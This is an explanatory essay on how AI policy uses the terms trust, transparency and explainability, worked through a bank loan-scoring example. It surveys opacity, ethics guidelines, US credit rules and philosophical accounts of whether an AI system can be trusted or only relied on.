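# Trust, transparency and explainability in AI: what the terms mean, who defined them and how the definitions are used

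## Why do AI policies depend on the words trust, transparency and explainability?

Governments, companies and professional bodies that write policies on artificial intelligence (AI) want systems that people can trust, and they often say that transparency and explainability help achieve this. Transparency means, roughly, that relevant information about an AI system, and about the people and processes behind it, is available to those who need it. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of how or why the system produced an output. Trust is harder to define. It involves depending on someone or something while vulnerable to being let down, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires and whether a machine is the kind of thing that can be trusted. The three terms spread quickly through ethics guidelines in the second half of the 2010s and have since entered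 financial supervision and legislation.

AI policies depend on these words because people act on, or live with, the outputs of systems that they can't check for themselves. They need information or an explanation from somebody else, or they have to take the system on trust. The words have to mean different things depending on who those people are, as the example of a bank loan shows.

### Who needs to know what about a loan

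Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. The model uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and past repayments, to estimate the chance of default. A loan officer then refuses the loan based on the score.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, work through nearly the same case. They argue that asking whether a system is understandable is useful only if we say to whom, and they sort the people around a system by role: its creators, its operators, the people who make decisions with it, the people those decisions affect, the people whose personal data trained it, and its examiners. A little surprisingly, they count the loan officer as an operator, because more senior staff have already decided what should happen at a given score and the officer only passes on the result. If that is right, an officer facing an upset applicant may not know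 why the risk score was high or why the bank chose that cut-off.

The officer mostly wants to check whether the recommendation on a particular application makes sense. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents a toolkit of explanation methods, also uses a bank as an example. If past officers wrote down their reasons, developers can build a system that gives the current officer a reason in the same form and language. The applicant wants an explanation tied to their own profile, so that they can contest the refusal or make changes that would lower their risk score. The officer sees many scores and may learn to recognize when they are wrong, while the applicant sees only one and had no say in whether the bank used a model.

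The bank's auditor reviews decisions already made. Tomsett and colleagues note that this requires either stored explanations or a system that can reproduce exactly the explanation it gave at the time. An auditor may also want to test altered applications to see how easily the outcome changes, which requires restoring the model as it was when it made the decision. That takes a lot of resources if the model keeps updating, and it doesn't help the applicant.

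Regulators are concerned with the bank as a whole. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 employees of three banks and two supervisory authorities in the Netherlands. The supervisors considered all ten items relevant on a list of information that might support an explanation, ranging from the reasons for a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for the system. Staff at one bank thought that supervisors of consumer credit needed only six, and left out the reasons for particular outcomes, the system's accuracy, the handling of feedback and the people who built it. Kuiper and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between banks and supervisors. For consumer credit, it looks at least as much like a gap between banks, since staff at the other bank they asked, which was also large and had the same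 supervisors, chose all ten. The sample is tiny, however.

The model was trained on past borrowers' repayment histories, often without their knowledge. These borrowers never see the model's outputs, so explanations of outputs are no use to them. Only information about the system and its data can help them.

### Written rules and learned models

Banks used scorecards and other simple algorithms long before anyone talked about explainable AI, and a written rule is more or less its own explanation. Dutch lending standards cap how much a person may borrow given their finances, and banks must respect the cap whatever an AI system indicates. According to Kuiper and colleagues, the standards are therefore the reason for most refusals. An applicant can at least dispute the cap, since people chose it.

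In a learned model, a training algorithm sets the numbers instead of a person. Developers give the algorithm records of past loans, including which ones defaulted, and it adjusts the numbers until the model's estimates fit the records. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, multiplies each fact about the applicant by a learned weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the weight on debt were 0.8, for example, each extra unit of debt would multiply the odds of default by e^0.8, or about 2.2, regardless of the applicant's other details. With ten or so variables, an analyst can follow the whole calculation on paper, but will find no reason for the 0.8 except that it fitted the records of past borrowers.

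By contrast, no single weight captures the effect of debt in a deep neural network or in a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees. The effect depends on the values of everything else in the application. Even someone with full access to the model's internals can't in practice trace how the input led to the output. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that people can fail to understand both the function a neural network has learned and the process by which training arrived at it.

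Not all learned models are black boxes. The Dutch banks mostly used logistic regression for lending in 2021, and some of their staff said explaining the models was not yet a worry. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that creditors have recently begun to use more complex models.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

People call a system a "black box" either because its workings are secret or because they are too complex to understand. Bank supervisors used the phrase well before the current wave of AI. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box poorly understood by a bank's own staff gives no confidence in its credit ratings, as Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues note in *Managing explanations* (2025).

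In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper about AI in medicine, the first arises when a developer deliberately keeps parts of a system, such as the training data, inside the organisation. The second arises when a user lacks the technical knowledge to understand what is disclosed. The third arises when the system's calculations do not translate into human reasoning, even if the developer is open and the user is an expert. Burrell wanted to match each form of opacity to a suitable remedy, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanations into a system can help when users lack expertise or the system is complex, but can do little when an organisation wants to keep a secret.

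Secrecy may well matter more in lending than the talk of neural networks too complex to understand suggests. One of the Dutch banks ran a mortgage model based on logistic regression with about ten variables, which is about as easy to understand as learned models get. The bank showed its employees only a traffic-light colour for each application and withheld the detail to stop anyone gaming the system. Employees used the model every day without knowing how it worked, although a colleague could have explained it to them in an afternoon.

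Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are suspicious of this sort of justification. They treat banks and other decision-makers as agents who are supposed to act for the public but may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They also define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that wins people outcomes they don't merit, so an applicant who pays off some debt after learning that it raises the risk score isn't gaming. They argue that a bank can disclose its error rates, including how they differ across social groups, without helping applicants cheat or giving away trade secrets, and that bad patterns in those figures should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. They think people overstate technical opacity, since an organisation can reveal a lot about even the most inscrutable model. That seems right for a regulator, but less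 clearly so for an applicant, who can know every error rate without knowing what went wrong with their own application.

Some explanations of credit scores make sense only to applicants who understand AI or higher mathematics, an expectation that *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers completely unrealistic for laypeople. Banks can also lack the expertise to understand their AI systems, because many buy them from suppliers. A survey of around 100 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms regard as most important, as reported by Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances,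 according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). A loan officer who uses a supplier's model is therefore trusting a bank that itself relies on the supplier's assurances.

### Guidelines, standards and laws

Anyone can write an ethics guideline, and companies, ministries, charities, a trade union federation and a political party have all done so. A guideline sets out principles that its writers may promise to follow, but usually no outside body can punish them for a breach.

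Technical standards come from specialist organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees agree on definitions, procedures and tests. Following a standard is generally voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, but even a voluntary standard can shape practice. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers define trustworthiness, using an ISO standard as the benchmark. In banking, "standards" also means the requirements that the Basel Committee and similar bodies agree internationally and national authorities then apply. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that such requirements on the use of models are mostly high-level, and that only a few national authorities have issued specific guidance.

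US creditors have had to state the "principal reasons" for turning someone down since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, decades before the AI debate. For a scored application, these must be factors that the creditor actually scored, and the creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The creditor does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant therefore has a legal right to reasons, but these fall well short of what many people would call an explanation.

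### The wave of guidelines

Most of the early policy writing on AI took the weakest of these forms. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for ethics guidelines up to April 2019 and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had produced one independently of an international organisation. (The search may have favoured documents in English.)

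Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them. Jobin and colleagues counted explainability, interpretability, disclosure and even "communication" as transparency, so a bank that promised to publish its data practices and a bank that promised to explain each refusal would both have added one to the total. Still, this grouping doesn't seem to be why transparency ranked first. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022) counts explainability as a separate principle, and transparency is still the most frequent one in both Europe and Asia.

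Trust appeared in only 28 documents, perhaps fewer than the current prominence of "trustworthy AI" would suggest. The guidelines mainly presented transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and only some presented it as a way to build trust. One guideline warned against trusting AI too much.

More surveys followed. *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* covers 70 documents from 2017 to 2020. It finds that transparency, privacy and security are the values invoked most often, and that "ethics" and related terms are poorly defined. A Council of Europe review covers 116 documents, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200.

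### What vague terms cost

Guidelines that agree on the need for transparency differ on what it requires. Jobin and colleagues found that guideline writers asked organisations to disclose, among other things, source code, the use of data, the limitations of a system, the evidence for using it, who is responsible for it and how much money has gone into it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical fixes. The breadth of the word helps explain its popularity. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, trace part of its appeal to the metaphor that seeing is knowing, which is so common that people barely notice it. The metaphor makes transparency sound good before anyone has said what will become visible. They also warn that organisations can use transparency to create opacity or to fend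 off regulation.

Specialists also confuse these terms. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, noted that writers use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, and offered definitions to clear up the confusion. After publication, they added notes admitting that they had used one source's definition of interpretability to define explainability, and had put the wrong term at the top of another source's scheme.

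Loan applicants are affected more concretely, even when the legal language is fairly precise. The official interpretation of the US credit rules gives two example methods for picking the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In an invented example, an applicant scores 12 points for length of employment and 15 for existing debt. If people who just passed average 20 and 18, the bigger shortfall is in employment, by 8 points to 3. If all applicants average 22 and 30, it is in debt, by 15 points to 10. Two lenders with identical scorecards and identical applicants could both follow the guidance and still list different reasons first, leading one applicant to pay off a loan and the other to stay in a job.

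Published statistics also may not show which borrowers get decisions that can be explained. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) examines credit scoring systems whose decisions can be fully explained for some borrowers but not others. Two lenders using such systems can report the same overall figures on how different groups fare, even though one sends far more of a disadvantaged group to the opaque part of its system. Either could call itself transparent on the basis of those figures, so a supervisor would have to ask specifically which borrowers get explainable decisions. In the African lending data that the paper analyses, the share of borrowers sent to the opaque part differed by 18 percentage points between rural and urban borrowers, and by 32 points between people with at most primary schooling and people with more.

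## What does it mean to trust someone or something?

Most philosophers think that trust is reliance with something added, but they disagree about what the addition is. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) use the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition of reliance, in which relying on a person, an artifact or a natural process to do something means acting on the supposition that it will. This doesn't require certainty, so a loan officer who approves an application because of a good score relies on the scoring model even if the officer has doubts about it.

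According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a survey of the field, philosophers agree that people who trust must accept some vulnerability and count on the other party to be both competent and willing. Trust is also usually limited to particular matters. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) treats it as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. Similarly, an applicant who gives a bank their statements for a credit decision may trust it with nothing else, so the bank would overstep if it used the statements to sell them insurance.

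### Goodwill and self-interest

Baier argues that trust is more than reliance because to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, their fear of punishment or their interest in your money. She distinguishes the two by how people can react if things go wrong. People who trust can feel betrayed, "or at least let down", while people who merely rely can only feel disappointed. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time, so they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

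People often hold both attitudes at once. Baier's shopper counts on the shopkeeper to guard against poisoned food out of concern for profit, and also trusts the shopkeeper not to want customers harmed. After a poisoning, the shopper may have to keep buying there without that trust.

Goodwill is hard to pin down, though. One of Baier's own examples is trusting enemies not to fire on a white flag, where any goodwill must be pretty thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects arguments that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. We seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. And the philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Zac Cogley answers that trust involves believing that the other person owes us goodwill.

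Karen Jones, writing in 1996, took up a different problem, that trust can be unwelcome. People sometimes mind being counted on, though nobody minds being thought kind. Jones therefore described trust as optimism about someone's goodwill and competence, together with an expectation that the thought of our counting on them will move them. Competence can include moral skills, such as knowing what honesty requires. On this view, trust differs from reliance because the person who trusts expects their dependence itself to influence the other person. The optimism also affects how people read evidence. It "restricts the inferences we will make" (Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and so makes trusting people easier to fool. An applicant who trusts the bank may read an odd refusal as a mistake, while a more suspicious applicant would see discrimination.

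Jones later dropped goodwill from her account of trust. If goodwill means friendly feeling, it excludes too much, and if it also covers conscientiousness and every other decent motive, it becomes "a meaningless catchall". In her newer account, trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to act. The drawback is that they must know about it, whereas Baier allows for trust that the trusted person never notices. The people who built the bank's model have probably never thought about the past borrowers whose records they used, so on Jones's later view it is hard to see how those borrowers could trust them.

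Russell Hardin, a political theorist, based trust on self-interest instead of goodwill. In his account, trustworthy people "encapsulate" your interests in their own because they want their relationship with you to continue, and trusting them makes sense when you can reasonably expect this. Self-interest describes commercial lending better than goodwill does. A bank that hopes to keep a customer for thirty years has a reason to care whether a mortgage would ruin them, but it has less reason to care about an applicant it has just turned away.

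The encyclopedia objects to Hardin's account with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His interest in the relationship is real and his conduct is reliable, but the women wouldn't call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability, not trustworthiness. This may be a bit hasty, because Hardin also treats trust as limited to particular matters. He could answer that the women can trust this man over pay and hours but not over much else.

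### Expectations and commitments

Customers rarely know what motivates a bank's staff, which is a problem for accounts that define trust by the trusted person's motives. Holton defines it by the attitude of the person who trusts. In his view, to trust someone is to take a "participant stance" towards them, treating them as responsible for what they do, and to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. This readiness is his test for trust, and it doesn't require believing in their goodwill. Margaret Urban Walker developed the idea further. She argues that when we trust people, we expect them to act as they should and don't merely predict that they will. On her account, their motives can include pride in a job or fear of penalties.

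The difference between Baier's and Walker's accounts matters in a regulated business. Suppose a loan officer treats applicants fairly only because the bank would otherwise pay a fine. On Baier's account, the applicants are relying on the officer's fear of the fine rather than trusting the officer, while on Walker's they can trust the officer, and the fine may be part of why that trust is sensible.

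Katherine Hawley thought Holton's stance covered too many cases. In one of her examples, one partner comes to rely on the other to make dinner every night, and regards the cook as a responsible person. If the cook never took this on as a duty, a night without dinner isn't a betrayal. In Hawley's account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment can be explicit or implicit, welcome or unwelcome, and it can come with a role. It doesn't matter why the person meets it.

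This gives outsiders a test they can apply, at least when the commitments are written down. US creditors have a legal duty to state their principal reasons for refusing credit, so an applicant can trust a bank to list the real ones. If the applicant also counts on the bank to lower its interest rates in spring because it did so last year, that is only reliance, since the bank never committed to it.

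The best counterexample to the account comes from Andrew Kirton. A navy ship sank, and enlisted men struggling in the water trusted their rescuers to ignore a duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, as they were committed to do, and one of the men felt betrayed. Kelsall thinks the account is right about commitment but wrong about reliance. In Kelsall's version, X trusts Y if X believes that Y would keep the commitment if X relied on it, so people can trust a bank they have never borrowed from.

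Philosophers have not agreed on one account, and some have concluded that trust is several different things. The commitment account looks the most usable for writing policy, because a supervisor can check what a bank has committed to do but can't audit its goodwill. It is also the least demanding, and some applicants will feel that a bank that is indifferent to them has not earned their trust just by keeping its commitments.

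### Trust as a calculated risk

Another tradition does without the extra ingredient. For the sociologist Diego Gambetta, trusting someone means thinking it likely enough that they will help us, or at least not harm us, to consider cooperating with them. The sociologist James Coleman gave a similar idea a mathematical form in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Placing trust is rational when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

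where p is the chance that the other party performs well, G is the gain if they do and L is the loss if they don't. Solving for p gives p > L/(G + L).

Suppose a loan officer is deciding whether to approve a loan on the model's recommendation. The bank gains 100 if the borrower repays and loses 900 if not, so approving makes money on average only if the chance that the recommendation is good exceeds 900/(100 + 900), or 0.9. At 0.95, the expected gain is 95 and the expected loss is 45, so the bank makes 50 on average. At 0.85, they are 85 and 135, so it loses 50. Collateral that cut the loss to 400 would lower the threshold to 0.8.

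The inequality compares relying on the model with doing nothing, but the officer can usually read the file and decide without the model. If the officer would be right 93% of the time, a model that is right 91% of the time passes Coleman's test but is still the worse choice, unless the time it saves makes up for the extra errors.

Calculation alone also can't separate trust from reliance. Zanotti and colleagues point out that they could reason the same way about a laptop battery, estimating from its age, condition and last charge whether it will last the afternoon. If trusting is only estimating chances and acting on them, they ask, how does it differ from relying on the battery? Defenders of the calculative view might reply that it doesn't, and that "trust" is just what we call the estimate when it concerns a person.

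A bigger gap, at least for lending, is that the gains and losses above are the bank's and leave out the applicant's. If the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank misses out on 100, while the applicant may miss out on a home. One could write a second inequality with the applicant's stakes in it, but Coleman's formula helps people decide whether to take a bet, and the bank has already made that decision for the applicant. The applicant chose to ask for a loan, not to have a model score them, and the other lenders in town may well use one too. Their position is closer to that of Baier's shopper, who still needs food after the poisoning.

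### Models from management and engineering

AI researchers have mostly borrowed their definitions of trust from other fields. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995) to explain why one person at work trusts another, at a time when companies were replacing supervisors with self-directed teams. They define trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness must come from an expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them.

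They put much of their effort into distinguishing trust from cooperation and predictability, and criticise Gambetta for conflating it with cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they don't trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, and for that reason nobody brings this boss bad news.

In the model, trust depends partly on three judgments about the other party. Ability is having the relevant skills, integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, and benevolence is, roughly, wanting what is good for the truster. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Trust and the perceived risk of the situation then determine whether the truster takes the risk. Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust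 from taking the risk, so someone can be willing to be vulnerable without ever acting on it.

Lee and See, prompted by both accidents and waste, adapted this work for machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, a person or an automated system, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person trusting it is vulnerable.

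In their account, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a system but be too busy to switch it on. A loan officer whose employer insists on the score relies on it every day, whether or not the officer trusts it.

Lee and See replace Mayer and colleagues' three qualities with performance, process and purpose. The table shows how each pair applies to a loan-scoring model.

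| Quality in a person | Counterpart in automation | What someone could check in a loan-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often borrowers default at each score |
| Integrity | Process: whether the algorithms suit the situation | Whether the model uses relevant facts in a sensible way |
| Benevolence | Purpose: whether people use the system as its designers intended | Why the bank built the model, and what it now uses it for |

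The concept of ability applies to software almost unchanged, but integrity applies only partly. An analyst can check whether a model's method suits the task. But integrity in a person means keeping to principles even when there is something to gain by dropping them, which doesn't apply to a logistic regression because it can't gain anything.

Benevolence mostly doesn't carry over to automation, and replacing it with purpose hides this. People who build an autopilot want roughly what the pilot wants, so a pilot who learns the designers' intentions learns that they mean well. Lee and See were thinking of operators like this. A loan applicant, however, is assessed by a model that the bank operates. The bank could use the model exactly as its designers intended, to make as much profit as possible from people with few alternatives. The model would then meet the criterion of purpose, but the applicant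 would have no reason to feel reassured.

More recently, the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman made a similar distinction. They studied the words people use about trust and found that the words fall into two groups, according to Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Performance trust concerns whether someone or something is reliable and capable, and moral trust concerns whether they are sincere and ethical. People tend to judge machines on performance and each other on both.

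Wood argues against leaving out the moral questions when the thing being trusted is a machine. Peacekeepers could find a lethal drone deeply untrustworthy while a regular army unit trusts the same drone completely. Similarly, a supervisor worried about loan losses and one worried about discrimination could disagree about whether to trust a scoring model, even if they agree about what it does.

### Trustworthiness and distrust

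Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, and trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing. Either can exist without the other. An applicant may trust a bank on good evidence and turn out to be wrong, and customers may distrust a bank that deserves their trust. People tend to merge the two in everyday talk, and so do some researchers. The trustworthiness in Mayer and colleagues' model is perceived trustworthiness, which a bank could raise with a better brochure without deserving more trust.

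Philosophers also differ on whether trustworthiness depends on who is doing the trusting. Zanotti and colleagues treat it as a property that a person has regardless of who trusts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly uses a thinner sense, in which someone is trustworthy *for me* if I can trust them. The thinner sense suits institutions better. Jones argues that being trustworthy can't be a virtue, because two people may count on us for incompatible things, and then we have to be untrustworthy to one of them. A loan officer could easily be in this position if the bank counts on the officer to keep the details of its scoring secret and an applicant counts on the same officer for a full explanation.

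Distrust is more than a lack of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* quotes Jones as writing that between the two "lies a neutral space". Most people, for example, probably neither trust nor distrust most banks. Declining to rely on someone isn't distrust either. You might not ask a colleague for help because she is busy, and she would have no reason to mind, though she would if she learned that you thought her incompetent or dishonest. Unreliability and untrustworthiness differ in much the same way. Metapsychology's *How To Be Trustworthy*, a review of Hawley's book of that name, describes untrustworthiness as a kind of vice, whereas people can be unreliable purely because of their circumstances.

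Hawley defined distrust to match her account of trust. You distrust someone if you believe they have a commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz objected with an example from finance. An investor buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The investor believes that the borrowers are committed to repaying and doesn't rely on them to do so, yet it seems wrong to call this distrust. The objection looks sound, since banks set money aside for bad loans and few people would say that they therefore distrust their customers. D'Cruz thinks that distrust also involves seeing someone as malevolent, incompetent or lacking integrity. These are roughly the opposites of the qualities on Mayer and colleagues' list.

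Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King Jr., argues that distrust can do some good by moving people to resist tyranny. She takes distrust to be a confident belief that others will not act justly. King believed this of white moderates, though he didn't think they wished him ill. A loan applicant from a group that lenders have long mistreated may have similar grounds for distrusting a bank, even if its staff are pleasant.

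Engineers use the word "distrust" differently. Lee and See define it as trust that falls short of what a system can do. By this definition, a pilot who only moderately trusts a nearly perfect autopilot distrusts it, but someone who correctly judges a system to be useless does not. Anyone comparing surveys needs to know which meaning the researchers intended. If 40% of a bank's customers say they don't trust its scoring model, the figure could include both people who suspect the bank of cheating them and people who had never heard of the model until the survey.

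### What AI researchers borrow

The review by Mehrotra and colleagues gives a rough idea of which definitions are commonly used. It covers two AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). The reviewers screened 235 papers that mention trustworthiness and kept 43 that engage with it. They sorted the understandings of trustworthiness in these papers into seven themes, one of which covers ready-made definitions. In that theme, seven papers use ability, benevolence and integrity, another adds predictability, and one works from the definitions of two standards bodies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and ISO. Baier, Hardin and Hawley don't feature in that theme.

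Management scholars probably owe this success to their short list of qualities, which fits easily into a questionnaire. Even so, nine of 43 papers is a minority, and more papers described trustworthiness through properties of the system or its makers. Transparency came up in 21 papers, explainability and accountability in 12 each, and reliability and safety in only three each. A reader of these papers could easily conclude that being trustworthy means being transparent, which none of the accounts of trust above would support.

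A few researchers have defined trust specifically for AI. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, whose work Zanotti and colleagues summarise, define trust in a medical AI system as a physician's willingness to rely on it without gathering further information about its capabilities. The physician at first checks how the system performs and keeps revising their view of it, and begins to trust it when they stop checking. This definition distinguishes trust from mere reliance without mentioning goodwill. But it seems to imply that a loan officer who stopped checking scores out of boredom trusts the model as much as one who stopped after a year of good results.

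Because trust has so many meanings, people can agree to a sentence about it while disagreeing about what the sentence means. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, worries that this could happen between developers and the public. Developers who call an AI system trustworthy may mean that the whole process behind its outputs gives people good reason to depend on it. Users may understand this as a moral promise, like one made between people. If the system then fails them, Isaac expects them to feel betrayed by the technology.

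Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust, the one researchers borrow most often, only for relationships with a party whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Because the restriction concerns perception, the definition would cover a customer who thinks the bank's chatbot has intentions of its own, but not a loan officer who thinks of the scoring model as a formula, however much the officer depends on it.

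## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers think that nobody can trust an AI system, however well it works. They regard talk of trust in AI as a category mistake, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what colour the number seven is. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trusting someone involves expecting them to act from a suitable motive, or holding them responsible for what they do.
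2. AI systems have no such motives and can't bear responsibility.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, and AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

This doesn't make a bank's scoring model untrustworthy. That word applies only to something that could have deserved trust, such as a loan officer who takes bribes.

The argument gained political importance in 2019, when the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) published ethics guidelines for what it called trustworthy AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, called the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* (2019) reprints the remark along with his charge of ethics washing. Metzinger added that an untrustworthy company with good, robust AI will behave unethically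 more effectively. That seems right whether or not AI itself can be called trustworthy, since a predatory lender could use an accurate model to choose which borrowers to exploit.

### Ryan's test of three accounts

Ryan (2020) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *In AI We Trust*, which tests AI against three families of accounts of trust. All three involve confidence that the other party will do something, belief in their competence, and vulnerability if they fail. Ryan thinks AI can meet these conditions. A loan officer can be confident in a scoring model and can suffer if it goes wrong, and the model's competence depends mostly on engineering. The accounts differ on whether a failure can be a betrayal and on what must motivate the trusted party.

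Affective accounts of trust, such as Baier's account and Jones's early one, require the trusted party to have goodwill. A programmer can give a system goals and make it imitate concern, but Ryan argues that the system feels nothing, so nothing matters to it, including whether someone is counting on it.

Normative accounts of trust concern what the trusted party ought to do. Ryan thinks the trusted party must understand the relationship, be able to judge whether to honour the trust, and be a suitable target for blame. For example, if you promise to keep a friend's secret and he tells you he has kidnapped a politician, you have to be able to see that you should break your promise. Ryan argues that AI doesn't meet these requirements because it can't be morally responsible for what it does.

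Rational accounts of trust, such as Coleman's, require only a sensible prediction, and AI easily meets that requirement. But Ryan thinks such a prediction is just reliance. He cites a version of the sexist employer example in which the employer behaves well only because he fears legal penalties. The women on his staff can predict his behavior, but it seems wrong to say they can trust him. Ryan also borrows two points from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. People with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, yet they may differ about whether to trust that person. And people sometimes trust others who have a bad record, as when they sign peace treaties with enemies who have broken earlier agreements.

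Defenders of rational accounts can answer O'Neill's points fairly easily. People with the same evidence may have different amounts to lose. If the gain from a peace treaty is nine times the loss (L) from another broken agreement, Coleman's threshold is L/(9L + L), or 0.1. It can therefore make sense to sign even when the enemy will probably cheat. Ryan's case against rational accounts thus rests mainly on betrayal. Anyone who doubts that trust always carries a risk of betrayal could accept everything Ryan says about machines and still say that the officer trusts the model.

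Betrayal by a machine is hard to imagine, though. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story about a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur won't run a red light when Tavani needs to rush his wife to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down but thinks it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, since the robot could not have acted against its programming.

In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) separate the claim that trust in AI is impossible from the claim that it is undesirable. Writers who make the first claim usually also make the second, but for different reasons. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that companies will escape liability by blaming their software's autonomy. Others worry that praising medical AI as trustworthy will devalue the trust people place in doctors, which depends on more than accuracy. Ryan shares some of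 these concerns and would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

### Trust as a way of influencing people

People say that they trust machines, and they also trust dogs and institutions. Drawing on the work of Jones and the philosopher Thomas Simpson, Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that the function of trust is to help people overcome their vulnerability to one another, and that it can do this only if the trusted party responds to it. Animals and institutions may be able to respond, but narrow AI, meaning a system built for particular tasks, can't.

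If a loan officer tells a colleague, "I'm counting on you to check this file properly," the colleague may well take more care, but saying the same to the scoring model would not change its scores.

This argument is better than the one from motives, at least for a scoring model, because it doesn't depend on a theory of machine feelings. It also gives a reason to reserve the word "trust" for people and institutions, since asking for trust can change how they behave. But it doesn't show that everyone who uses the word more loosely is confused.

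### Giving AI a little agency

Some defenders of trust in AI reply that machines have enough agency to be trusted. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument by Georg Starke and colleagues that if a door key can be an agent in a minimal sense, so can an AI system. The example is a type of Berlin key that people can't take out of the lock without locking the door, so it helps to make them lock up. Melvin Chen similarly credits AI systems with "derived intentionality", which comes from the people who made them.

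Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the right kind of agency for trust, and their doubt seems justified. The key influences people, but nobody would hold it responsible for a burglary. A scoring model is more important than a key because it influences far more people, but it is no more able to take responsibility for a refusal.

### Trust without questioning

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust things that are not agents. He defines trusting something as relying on it with an unquestioning attitude, which means being disposed both to accept immediately that it will do what we rely on it to do and to dismiss questions about whether it will. A climber can trust a rope in this sense, and all of us trust the ground. Nguyen thinks such trust lets us build other people and things into our own agency, as a violinist does with a bow.

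This account fits ordinary speech, and it may explain why people feel more than disappointment when a phone they depend on fails. But it gives odd results for some human cases. Kant's neighbours would have trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, though Baier offers them as a clear case of mere reliance. And a bank manager who reviews every file because the regulator requires it may still trust the officer who prepared them.

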